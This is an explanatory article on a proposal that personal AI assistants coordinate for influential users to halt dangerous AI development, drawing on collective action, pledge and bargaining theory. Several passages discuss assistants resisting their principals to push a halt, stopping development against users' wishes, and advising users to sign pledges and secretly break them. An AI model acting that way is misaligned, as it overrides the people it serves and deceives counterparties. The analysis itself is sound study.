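# Personal AI assistants coordinating for their users to steer the future and halt dangerous AI development

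## The proposal and the ideas behind it

In mid-2026 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss advanced AI and its dangers, proposed using existing AI systems to keep advanced AI under control. Influential people would each get a personal AI assistant. The assistants would coordinate on behalf of their users to steer the future, and they would halt further AI development once it became too dangerous. The plan requires "a critical mass of key people", and the commenter thought it "one of the more promising paths to a good future". The comment appeared below *Guardian Angels*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen.

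The proposal takes up the first two sentences of a longer comment about what sort of character a personal AI ought to have. The commenter does not list the key people, describe the agreements or explain who would enforce them. Several other writers have proposed closely related ideas, and they disagree about who should have such assistants, how much the assistants should do, and whether a halt is the aim or only one possible result.

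### Assistants and their principals

A personal assistant here means an AI system that advises one person and acts for them, with continuing access to their information and accounts. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues, and then trained further to be a helpful conversational partner. Other software lets the model read its user's messages, run programs and send mail. After each step, this software returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought that OpenClaw, a program of this type, was already well beyond older assistants such as Apple's Siri.

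In law and economics, the principal is the person an agent acts for. Principals have always had trouble with agents whose interests differ from their own. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a good price, and the seller cannot easily tell. The problem is worse with AI agents because companies with their own interests build them. Gwern (2025) calls today's chatbot characters "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners". Those owners earn money from subscriptions and advertising and, according to Gwern, would earn far more by replacing users than by helping them.

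Aligning an AI system means making it reliably try to do what someone wants. That someone could be its maker, humanity as a whole, or the one person it serves. Personal alignment is alignment with that one person. If a user wanted help hiding a product defect from a regulator, an assistant aligned only with the user would help, one aligned with humanity would refuse, and the response of one aligned with its maker would depend on the maker's liability.

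It can also be unclear what a principal wants. A reader of *Guardian Angels* raised the case of a woman addicted to online sports betting: should her assistant find her better odds or help her stop? Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, leans towards the second answer. His proposed advisors owe their users something like a trustee's duty and advise in the user's "higher order, reflected best interest". The distinction matters for a halt because the founder of an AI company may currently want to build the most capable system before anyone else, and an assistant that serves this want will help the founder race. An assistant that serves the founder's considered interest might argue for stopping, if that is what the founder would choose after enough thought. But it would then be resisting its principal's instructions, and the principal can switch it off.

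### A helpful character or a copy of the user

Gwern's "guardian angels" are digital twins, models trained to reproduce one person's personality, values and preferences. The term comes from industrial engineering, where a digital twin is a computational model that precisely mirrors a physical system. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) disputes that the term fits language models. The commenter likes the idea of an AI with a single user's values, but rejects copying that user's personality and outputs.

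One reason is that many preferences refer to the person who has them. Suppose a woman named Maria thinks, "I want my savings to be safe." A twin model that learns to imitate her learns to say the same thing, but the imitation doesn't determine whom "I" refers to. If it comes to refer to the twin, Maria has a rival with her talents that is as self-interested as she is. Another reader gave the humorous example of a twin that knows it is faster and more charismatic than the original and spends its time courting the twins of attractive women.

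Gwern writes that a guardian angel is "by definition, allied with its principal and shares its values and goals". This doesn't answer the objection, because the rival twin also shares Maria's values, at least in the sense that it would describe itself the same way. Elsewhere, the essay offers a better reply. Gwern's model would keep asking its principal questions and learning from the corrections, so the principal would soon correct a twin that had begun to serve its own interests, provided the resulting errors were ones the principal could see.

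The other reason is that a guardian angel is supposed to emulate its principal's outputs "but with higher quality", and the commenter replies that this phrase contains nearly all of the alignment problem. Anyone who could take an emulated human, make it smarter, make it loyal to the original and keep its values from being strangely corrupted would have come close to solving AI alignment. Gwern concedes that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problem, and asks only that a twin's values drift too slowly to matter much within one human lifetime.

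So the commenter prefers the assistant persona, the helpful character that developers train a language model to play for all users. The commenter grants that it has plenty of faults, but argues that because it is a single character, researchers can concentrate their alignment work on it and then configure it for a particular person. It is uncertain how much of a model's behaviour this character governs. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, consider whether there are sources of agency outside the Assistant persona an important open question.

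The preference has a drawback. If most key people use the same few characters from the same few developers, a flaw in one character, or an instruction its developer has hidden in it, affects a large part of the coalition at once. The coalition would also depend on those developers, and Gwern wanted to escape that dependence.

### Why some people want a halt, and why they do not simply stop

People who favour a halt mostly have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. They fear that its makers could not control it. Even Gwern, who is optimistic about aligning a model to one person, writes that "No one knows how to solve AI alignment in general". Goldhaber also worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design and build more capable ones and each generation may speed up the next. Goldhaber quotes the forecaster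 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects that this would likely confer a decisive military advantage.

Another worry is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without a runaway system. In the version in Gwern's essay, firms keep human workers only until they can do without them, and it is unclear where people's power would come from after that. None of this is generally agreed. Goldhaber, who opposes uncontrolled intelligence explosions, accepts that reasonable people differ on whether the danger is real and whether the world could coordinate to avoid it.

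A halt, in this debate, is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI systems, either for a time or until some condition is met. Existing systems, including the assistants, would keep running. The halt matters to the proposal because the commenter considers present assistants aligned enough for many purposes, but explicitly excepts "building or becoming" a superintelligence. A halt would keep AI development short of that point. Without one, the assistants' successors would eventually reach a level at which the commenter no longer trusts them.

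Why, then, do developers who share the fear not stop by themselves? The usual answer is that they face a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. A little algebra makes the structure plain. Let there be *n* developers. Each gains *g* from continuing, and each one that continues imposes an expected harm *h* on every developer, itself included. A developer that stops gives up *g* and spares itself only *h*, so it does better to continue whenever *g* is greater than *h*. If all of them stop together, each gives up *g* and avoids *nh*. The trap therefore exists whenever

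*h* < *g* < *nh*.

Suppose there are five developers, and each one that continues gains 3 but does 1 unit of harm to every developer, including itself. All five continue, and each ends at 3 − 5 = −2. If they had all stopped, each would have ended at 0. A developer that stopped alone would have ended at −4, because the other four would still have harmed it.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a case that may be common. A developer who expects catastrophe may want to stop, and may continue only because others seem certain to build dangerous AI anyway. A credible assurance that the others will stop is enough for that developer. Stopping a developer who would happily continue while the others stopped takes something stronger, such as inspections and penalties. How much assistants could help depends a good deal on which kind of developer is more common, because assistants talking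 to each other can provide assurance more easily than they can enforce an agreement.

"Critical mass" can mean either the number of participants beyond which others join of their own accord or the number needed to achieve the aim. Someone who will sign a public call for a halt only after a thousand others have signed is waiting for the first kind. For a halt, the two numbers may be very different. Three of four leading companies might stop, with the support of many of their employees, while the fourth carried on and hired the researchers the others no longer needed. A board can also dismiss a chief executive who cancels a profitable project, so a sufficient coalition would probably have to include the board, and perhaps the investors behind it.

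### The premises

The proposal depends on at least six claims. Each is followed by the title of the later section that tests it.

1. Present assistants are capable enough to help people coordinate on matters of this weight. (*Experiments with assistants that act for different people*)
2. They are aligned with their users well enough for uses short of superintelligence. (*Can an assistant speak for its user?*)
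3. Enough key people will adopt them. (*Personal assistants in use and who controls them*)
4. Assistants that act for different people can reach agreements with one another. (*How assistants could turn private concern into joint action*, for the theory, and *Experiments with assistants that act for different people*, for the trials)
5. Those agreements can stop AI development. (*Attempts to slow AI and what a halt would require*)
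6. All of this can happen in time. (*Attempts to slow AI and what a halt would require*)

In the LessWrong discussion, one sceptic challenged the claim about capability, pointing out that ordinary consumer hardware cannot run the best open-weight models (those that anyone may download), and that even these are weaker than the best closed models. Users would have to rent computing power, which brings security risks, or use weaker systems against stronger ones. The objection applies more to a scheme for the whole population than to one for key people, who can afford the best commercial models. But those people would then be relying on the companies whose work they might want to stop.

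On alignment, the commenter distinguishes between AI systems by how powerful they are. The stakes of the task seem to matter as well. Booking flights without error doesn't show that an assistant could handle a negotiation over the future of an industry, in which some parties would have strong reasons to deceive or manipulate it. Another participant in the discussion of *Guardian Angels* described personas as a thin veneer over the underlying text predictor and expected that attackers would always find some way to disrupt the model's behavior. That participant was discussing twins, but the remark applies equally to the assistant persona.

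The claim that agreements can stop development is different, because no improvement in the assistants would make it true. An assistant has only the powers its user can give it, so it cannot shut down someone else's data centre. For assistants to halt AI development as the commenter describes, people with authority would have to act. For example, a chief executive could cancel a training run, or a minister with the means to enforce an order could sign one. The agreement would also have to bind companies and states that never joined.

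More capable assistants would be better at coordination, but the progress that improves them also brings AI closer to the point where it becomes dangerous. The plan can therefore work only while assistants are good enough to arrange a halt but not yet too powerful to be trusted to do it. The commenter describes current assistants as "smarter than many humans" but still short of superintelligence, which implies that this period has begun.

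If each of the six claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 per cent. The claims are surely not independent, though, because a few early agreements that worked would encourage adoption. The plan would still have some value if one claim failed, since assistants that could not bring about a halt might help their users agree on safety standards or on warnings to the public.

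The proposal also depends on an unstated premise that enough users want a halt, or would come to want one on good advice, and that they would judge development "too dangerous" at roughly the same time. Personal alignment does not ensure this. If most key people would rather race, well-aligned assistants will help them race, and assistants that stopped AI development against their users' wishes would be clearly misaligned. The proposal is therefore most plausible if many influential people are privately worried but keep going because they expect no one to stop with them, and least plausible if they have weighed the danger and decided to go on.

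### Variants of the idea

The proposals in this family differ along three axes, beginning with who gets an assistant. The commenter's answer is key people. Gwern would begin with power users such as chief executives and researchers and move down the market later, which follows almost automatically from the price: as of mid-2026, Gwern thinks a designer should aim at a system that costs more than $1,000 a month. Others want an assistant for everybody. A reader on LessWrong suggested an intermediate course, in which one team of guardian angels would survey randomly chosen people about what AI should work on, much as a lottery might fill the seats of a parliament. A small group of key people can move faster, and the power to cancel a project already lies with some of them. They also have no mandate from anybody else, a difficulty that belongs to *Would such coordination be legitimate?*

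Proposals also differ in what the assistant may do. The most cautious only let it advise. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes tools that summarise the considerations behind a decision, ask their user probing questions and push back where that would help. One LessWrong reader wanted an assistant that would also recall how its user handled a similar case and offer to do the same again once the user agreed. Gwern goes furthest and would let people delegate political participation to a guardian angel that consults its user only when uncertain. Politicians' guardian angels could hold an emergency debate at four in the morning while every human slept. Delegation avoids waiting for a decision from a person who may be slow, busy or asleep, but it also removes a point at which that person might have noticed a mistake.

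Finally, the proposals differ in whether they aim to steer events in general or to bring about a halt in particular. Goldhaber's advisors would serve everyone, including governments, and would only advise. Goldhaber expects that honest advice would lead people away from an intelligence explosion if the danger is real. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed giving every person an AI representative that could both advise and act. His proposal is meant to remedy gradual disempowerment and does not aim for a halt. Seb Krier's "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (September 2025) also gives everyone an assistant with delegated powers, which would bargain with other people's assistants over all kinds of conflicts of interest.

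The commenter's version thus combines a narrow membership with wide powers, and it is the only one that includes a halt among the things the assistants should be ready to do. Goldhaber warns against going further in that direction, arguing that advisors built to advocate a particular policy would forfeit the trust that makes coordination possible. Goldhaber also does not assume that wise advisors would recommend halting superintelligence at all. The warning points to a problem for anyone who hopes to recruit key people from AI companies, because an executive who suspects that an assistant's makers decided in advance whether it would recommend a halt has a good reason to use a different assistant.

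## How assistants could turn private concern into joint action

The proposal's best hope lies with influential people who are privately worried but expect no one to join them in stopping. A good deal of theory, most of it far older than language models, describes how groups get out of that position. It gives this hope some support and helps separate what assistants could achieve by passing on information from what would need enforcement.

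### Common knowledge

People who share a worry may not change their behaviour if each holds it privately. Suppose Anna and Boris run rival AI companies. A mutual friend tells Anna that Boris is worried, and on another day tells Boris that Anna is worried. Each now knows that the other is worried. But Anna doesn't know that Boris has heard about her worry, so for all she knows he still expects her to race and will race himself. If the friend had told them both together over dinner, Anna would not have had this doubt. They would have had common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

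Goldhaber wants AI advisors to turn private concern into joint action on an enormous scale. His argument starts with advisors that people consult and trust, and that deserve this trust because they consistently use reliable methods for finding out what is true. They also need a shared foundation of reasoning, so that one person's advisor can rely on the conclusions of another's. If all this holds, and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, the advisors will tell their users to avoid one. Each advisor can also infer that nearly everyone else has an equally good advisor, which has presumably reached a similar conclusion. Users therefore learn about the danger and learn that other people probably know about it too. People who had kept quiet speak up, others follow, and a "preference cascade" runs through a large majority of the public. Goldhaber thinks this would be "stronger than a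 poll or petition" and would halt the race towards self-improving superintelligence.

He applies the same idea to governments. A state that fears a rival's breakthrough may be tempted to sabotage the rival's AI systems, and a misreading on either side could lead to catastrophe. If all governments had good strategic advisors, and knew that the others had them too, they would at least understand their strategic situation. The advisors could also recommend hardware and institutions that would let states check on each other.

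The requirement of shared reasoning is related to a well-known theorem. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if their final estimates of a probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates are equal. Goldhaber mentions the theorem in a note but does not rely on it, since he does not assume that the advisors are perfectly rational. The theorem also covers only beliefs. Two people can agree that a superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone and still disagree about building it, because one of them is seventy and ill and hopes for a cure. Goldhaber would answer that many people, and perhaps all, stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, so honest advice about their interests would lead them to the same conclusion. That seems plausible for most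 of the public, but less obvious for the head of the leading company.

Goldhaber's refusal to build advisors that argue for a particular policy follows from how the cascade works. If an advisor would recommend a halt whether or not AI was dangerous, its recommendation is not evidence of danger, and a user who knows this has no reason to change their mind, even if a million other people received the same recommendation. Agreement among advisors could also become weak evidence by accident. If most advisors run on a handful of models, a million matching recommendations are closer to a handful of independent opinions than to a million.

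Goldhaber himself worries that flattering advisors might entrench whatever each user already believes. He also worries that AI companies have an incentive to steer their products away from talk of catastrophe, and that ordinary users may be unable to tell truthful advisors from those merely sold as truthful. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect users to check too little. Verifying an assistant's answers takes one user's time, but everyone benefits from living among people who verify. In Hila's model, users who each sensibly come to rely on AI can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, and their shared standards of evidence then decay. Hila thinks communication and institutional norms can prevent this, but someone has to establish those norms before the cascade can be trustworthy.

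### Thresholds and the people who start

Even people who are sure that others agree with them may not want to go first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) models this by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter mostly writes about riots, but the model also fits strikes, because a worker runs the greatest risk when few others are striking.

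In an example from Granovetter, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

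In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who are acting at time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the movement stops growing at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for a cascade to reach everyone: at each level *L* from 0 up to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less. The second crowd fails at *L* = 1, where only the instigator qualifies. In their most extreme example, every member of a group would act if just one other person did, and they all wait forever because nobody has a threshold of 0.

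The silence of AI executives is weak evidence about what they want, because they could stay silent whether they secretly want to stop or are content to continue. Somebody has to find out, and an executive may tell an assistant in confidence what they would never tell a rival or a journalist.

Suppose each member of the second crowd tells an assistant their threshold, and the assistants pass the numbers to a mediator that everyone trusts. The mediator sorts them from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* such that the *k*th lowest threshold is no more than *k* − 1. The *k* people with the lowest thresholds can then act together, because each will have at least as many companions as they asked for. Here *k* is 100, so the whole crowd can act at once. The mediator could also get everyone to act by coordinating only two people. After the instigator has acted, the two people with threshold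 2 are each waiting for one more person. If the mediator gets them to act at the same moment, each has two companions. The person with threshold 3 then sees three people acting and joins them, and the rest follow in turn, so all 100 people riot instead of only the instigator.

A mediator can help only if there is a group whose members would all act together. If five of ten executives would never stop development, and each of the other five would stop only if at least six others did, no such group exists. Some users will also overstate how many others they need, so that others take the early risks. And a list of senior people who would oppose their own companies' plans would be a valuable target for thieves.

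Macy and Evtushenko found that cascades are less fragile when people are a little erratic. When they let simulated people join slightly too early or hold back slightly too long, most of the unpredictability disappeared (in one setting, people departed from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average). Someone who joins early keeps the cascade going where it would otherwise have stalled. Real executives are presumably erratic too, and may need less help than Granovetter's crowd. Assistants might even make cascades more fragile, because an assistant instructed to commit its user after nine others, and never after eight, would remove some of this helpful erratic behaviour.

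Granovetter's model counts everyone equally, while the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell focused on the people whose contributions matter most. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that rational people will not work for a good that nobody can withhold from them, because they can free ride, enjoying it while others contribute. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell reply that whether people contribute depends on how contributions turn into results. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira had worked out two cases in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (1985). With diminishing returns, the earliest contributions have the most effect, so a few keen people provide the good and everyone else free rides. With increasing returns, the earliest contributions achieve almost nothing, so it is hard to begin, but once a critical mass has made them, others gain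 by joining. By "critical mass" they mean the interested and resourceful people themselves, rather than a number of participants.

A public warning about AI probably has diminishing returns, since the first few famous names have most of the effect. A halt looks like a case of increasing returns. If one of four leading companies stops, the world is not much safer, and the last company's decision matters most. For such cases the theory favours contracts, but Oliver and Marwell never thought that contracts would "just 'happen'". An organiser has to do the work of contacting people and putting the agreement together. Centola (2013) points out that even rich and highly motivated people have to find out who else is interested and how best to work together. Assistants are well suited to this work because they can make thousands of discreet enquiries for very little money.

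The theory also gives some support to recruiting key people. Oliver and Marwell, with Ralph Prahl, modelled campaigns in which an organiser who had passed the necessary minimum gained more by reaching additional people, or people with greater resources, than by reaching people who cared more. For a halt, recruiting a lukewarm board chair may therefore help more than recruiting a passionate junior engineer. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell showed that a larger group is more likely to contain a critical mass when a good takes about the same resources to provide however many people share it. Protection from a runaway AI is such a good, so the size of the threatened population does not count against success. But every additional company that can build dangerous AI also has to stop, which increases the effort required.

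### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. Its value depends on what a developer could gain by racing while everyone else slowed down. Take two developers, with these payoffs to either of them:

| Own choice | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Suppose the lone racer gets 3. A developer who is sure what the other will do then does best to do the same, since slowing together gives each 4 rather than 3, and racing together gives each 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the other developer slows with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so slowing is better only when *q* is greater than one half. With a conditional pledge, neither developer has to guess *q*. Each signs a promise to slow that takes effect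 once the other has signed. Signing is safe, because the signer can still race if the other refuses. Once both have signed, neither would gain by breaking the promise, so they need no inspectors or fines.

The pledge becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five developers. One that slows gets a payoff of 4 if all the others slow and 0 otherwise, while one that races gets 3 if all the others slow and 1 otherwise. If each of the others slows independently with the same probability, that probability must be above about 84 per cent for slowing to have the higher expected payoff. With ten developers, it must be above about 93 per cent. Few executives are that confident about their competitors, but a pledge signed by every developer could give them that confidence.

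Now suppose the lone racer gets 5. Racing is better whatever the other developer does, because 5 is more than 4 and 1 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers will gladly sign, since they prefer 4 each to 1 each, and then either can gain 1 by secretly breaking the promise. However well their assistants communicate, this temptation remains. If someone detects a violation with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, breaking the pledge is worth 5 − *pF*, and keeping it is the better choice only if

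*pF* > 1.

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 2. If they catch one in ten, it must be greater than 10, more than twice what the developer would have gained from honest cooperation. With these numbers, a penalty that meets this condition also deters a developer who suspects the other of cheating, because racing in reply would be worth 1 − *pF*, which is less than 0.

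The penalty can be the loss of future cooperation instead of a fine. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which Hila recalls, programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and the successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose instead that one violation ends cooperation between the two developers for good. The violator then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 4 each time, so keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always above one in four. Fishing villages can rely on this penalty, but AI developers may not be able to, because a company that expects its secret project to put it permanently ahead doesn't expect another round.

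Pledges with penalties for breaking them have worked well in some models. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) simulated a short race for supremacy in AI. Developers could choose whether to enter binding agreements to act safely, and only those who broke an agreement faced sanctions. This led to good social outcomes in every scenario the model covered, whereas sanctions on all risk-taking sometimes did harm. But in the model, either an institution or the other developers always punish those who break an agreement.

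Punishing is itself a contribution to the common good, so each developer would rather leave it to the others. A halt probably still needs punishments. Enforcing unanimity takes fewer punishments than rewards, because rewards have to go to everyone who complies and punishments only to those who don't. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives* (Oliver, 1984) tested both with 54 groups of four people, who played the weak side in a game where cooperation meant refusing to ally with a stronger player. Punishments significantly increased cooperation, but rewards did not. In many groups, though, the power to punish also did harm by making spirals of retaliation more likely.

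AI could make a stranger kind of enforcement possible. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report led by Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) draw attention to "programme equilibrium", in which each party hands its decision to a computer program and lets the other party read the code. The simplest suitable program slows if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise races. If both developers submit it, both slow. A developer who submits anything else faces an opponent that races, and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable, even though a developer who raced while the other slowed would get 5. However, an assistant can only bind itself over actions that it carries out, such as releasing money from an escrow account. The company's engineers could still start the training run.

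Better communication can thus show people who else is worried and, when nobody gains by cheating, reassure them that the others will follow through. When someone could gain by cheating, someone else needs enough access to detect it and enough authority to punish it. The payoffs can also change, because they depend partly on what developers believe. A chief executive who comes to think that the winner of the race would lose control of what it had built no longer expects the payoff of 5 in the corner of the table. If Goldhaber's advisors could honestly establish that the winner would lose control, they might do more for a halt than even a well-drafted pledge would.

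### Cheaper bargaining

Another way to slow a developer that would gain by racing is to pay it. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960. Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 of damage to a neighbour's laundry, and a filter would cost $60. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the neighbour can pay it between $60 and $100 to install one. The filter goes in either way, and the law determines only who pays. But if the transaction costs of finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them come to $50, they exceed the $40 the bargain would save, and the smoke continues. According to Friedman, in *Postscript to Coase*, Coase meant the article as a criticism of economists who reasoned as if transaction costs were zero.

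Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could bring transaction costs close to zero. Krier wants each person's agent to know their preferences in detail. A delivery lorry's agent would face a higher price to enter a street where a child with asthma lives, and would pay it or take another route. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Some economists have speculated about such a "Coasean Singularity", a phrase quoted in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026).

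In theory, the idea works for the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose each developer promises to pay the other 2 for slowing. If both slow, the payments cancel out and each still has 4. A developer that races while the other slows gets 5 but pays 2, leaving it with 3. A developer that slows while the other races ends up with 2, compared with 1 if it had also raced. Each developer now does better by slowing, whatever the other does. But someone must verify that the other developer has slowed, and someone must collect from a developer that refuses to pay.

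*The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion about a different race, in which firms automate more than is good for them collectively. Each firm's automation harms the others through the product market, so no deal between a firm and its own workers can fix the problem. A deal among all the firms would address that harm, but each would still have an incentive to break it. The paper finds that this obstacle would remain "even with costless negotiation".

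There may also be no stable bargain. Suppose any two of three companies could make 100 between them by racing together, while all three could share 120 by slowing. To keep any pair from leaving the pact, every pair must receive at least 100, which would take at least 150 in total. The companies have only 120, so however they divide it, some pair can do better by leaving. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes the "endless recontracting" that can result when three or more parties bargain. Coase wrote that examples of this kind had not changed his views, but faster negotiation could just mean faster recontracting.

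Large groups also face a more familiar problem, the holdout who refuses to sign without an absurd payment. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could join a bargaining club, in which each privately states the least they would accept and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price, but that isn't quite right if the offer must satisfy every member. Suppose ten owners would each accept $10,000 and the builder would pay up to $150,000 in total. If one owner says $14,000, the common price rises to $14,000, the builder still agrees, and that owner gains $4,000 by lying. Krier also proposes a recurring tax on the price each owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive but would be harder to apply to claims about how much someone fears a superintelligence.

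Buyers have the opposite incentive. If the public had to pay AI companies to stop, each person's assistant could understate how much its user wanted a halt, to try to get others to pay instead. Assistants that knew their users perfectly would be better at this, too.

Bargaining also leaves out people with nothing to trade. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash, and that societies must decide who starts with which rights before bargaining begins. For community questions, Krier would therefore replace money with equal votes, and would subsidise agents for those who can't afford them. (*What happens when companies and governments have assistants too* covers what richer and stronger parties do with better agents.) All of this depends on each agent being aligned with its own user. Krier calls this the hardest part but doesn't offer a solution,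 as Sosebee (2026) notes in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*.

Krier would not use this kind of bargaining for the worst dangers. If a discovery let a single actor threaten civilisation, Krier thinks the state should forbid its use: "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" Krier's examples are pathogens and easily made nuclear weapons, and he rejects the idea that AI itself needs a single central authority. But anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous enough to halt would presumably class it with these examples. For them, Krier's essay is an argument for leaving the halt to governments, with assistants in a supporting role.

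The supporting tools could be fairly ordinary. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes several that could help with the obstacles discussed so far. A networking tool would introduce people who ought to know each other, which is the organiser's task in Oliver and Marwell's theory. Fast facilitation would show a group where its members agree and disagree. In automated negotiation, each party's agent would deal with a neutral system that can use confidential information to search for terms everyone likes. Cheap automated arbitration would settle disputes about what an agreement requires.

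Confidential monitoring is the most important tool for the harder pledge game. An AI auditor could examine a developer's records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. A rival would learn whether the pledge was being kept without learning any trade secrets. This raises *p*, the chance of detection, and so lowers the penalty the parties need. However, the auditor would have to cope with a company that fed it false records, which is a much harder technical problem than summarising a meeting. The same secrecy would also help companies that wanted to fix prices or a small group planning to seize power.

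### Assistants loyal to one person

In their report's chapter on cooperation, Gabriel and colleagues find that assistants could help or hinder it. If users volunteer information, networked assistants could find choices that are better for everyone, such as routes that avoid a traffic jam. Assistants could also mediate between groups and strengthen the loose acquaintanceships through which a critical mass of cooperators first forms.

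For an assistant aligned only with its user, defection may be the rational course. In the game where a lone racer gets 5 and nobody is watching, the best private advice to a developer is to sign the pledge and break it, and an assistant that gives this advice is doing its job. People often hold back from defecting because they care about norms and their reputation. Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants will give many users a powerful way to pursue their interests without those restraints. Where a law settles the matter, developers can build it into the assistant, with penalties for any provider that lets its users defect. But nobody can specify in advance how every dilemma should be resolved. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of how far each country should stop using polluting energy, and the pace of AI development seems no easier to settle. A constraint that made an assistant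 put the common good first would also make it less loyal to its user, and that loyalty was the reason for having a personal assistant.

Some experimental evidence suggests that selfish advice from AI assistants affects people more than cooperative advice does. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,283 people played repeated games in small groups, contributing to a common fund to avert a shared loss. AI assistants that encouraged cooperation, with arguments fitted to each player's attitude towards others, increased contributions and helped more groups succeed, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for selfishness had a larger, harmful effect that lasted much longer. The players were strangers, so the result may not apply to executives who have known each other for years,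 but it suggests that one good conversation with an assistant won't keep people to a pledge for long.

Commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Gabriel and colleagues expect that the most successful assistants, from their users' point of view, will be those that commit "the fastest and the hardest". A company's assistant might announce, irrevocably, that the company will race until every competitor has stopped. This could bring about a halt if only one company does it, but if two do, neither can stop because each must wait for the other to stop first.

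Assistants acting on each other's signals could also set off an unintended cascade. The report describes the crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes, until an automatic pause in trading broke the cycle. A false report of a dangerous AI system might likewise push a network of assistants past one threshold after another before their users had heard about it. Requiring a person to confirm each commitment would guard against this, but would lose some of the speed that made delegation attractive.

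## What happens when companies and governments have assistants too

Companies and governments can have AI assistants too, and most can afford better ones than their customers, employees or citizens can. In 2025, people who study gradual disempowerment debated whether this would cancel out the benefit of a personal assistant. They mentioned halting AI development only in passing, and most were considering assistants for everyone, not for a few key people. Their arguments are still the main theoretical objection to the proposal, though some are much weaker when the aim is narrower.

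### Why being needed protects people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work and the thinking, which limits how badly they can treat people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in this way.

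The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because they have jobs too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and producers have less incentive to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has less reason to please its citizens. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025.

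Competition could push companies to give up human control even if nobody intends it. Suppose two rival companies each hand their planning to an AI. One asks for as much market share as possible. The other asks for the same but requires that human managers keep the final say, so it loses a day whenever a decision has to wait for them. If only one company survives, it will probably be the first. Real markets often have room for both, and shareholders have an interest in keeping control of what they own, so the pressure may be weaker than in this example.

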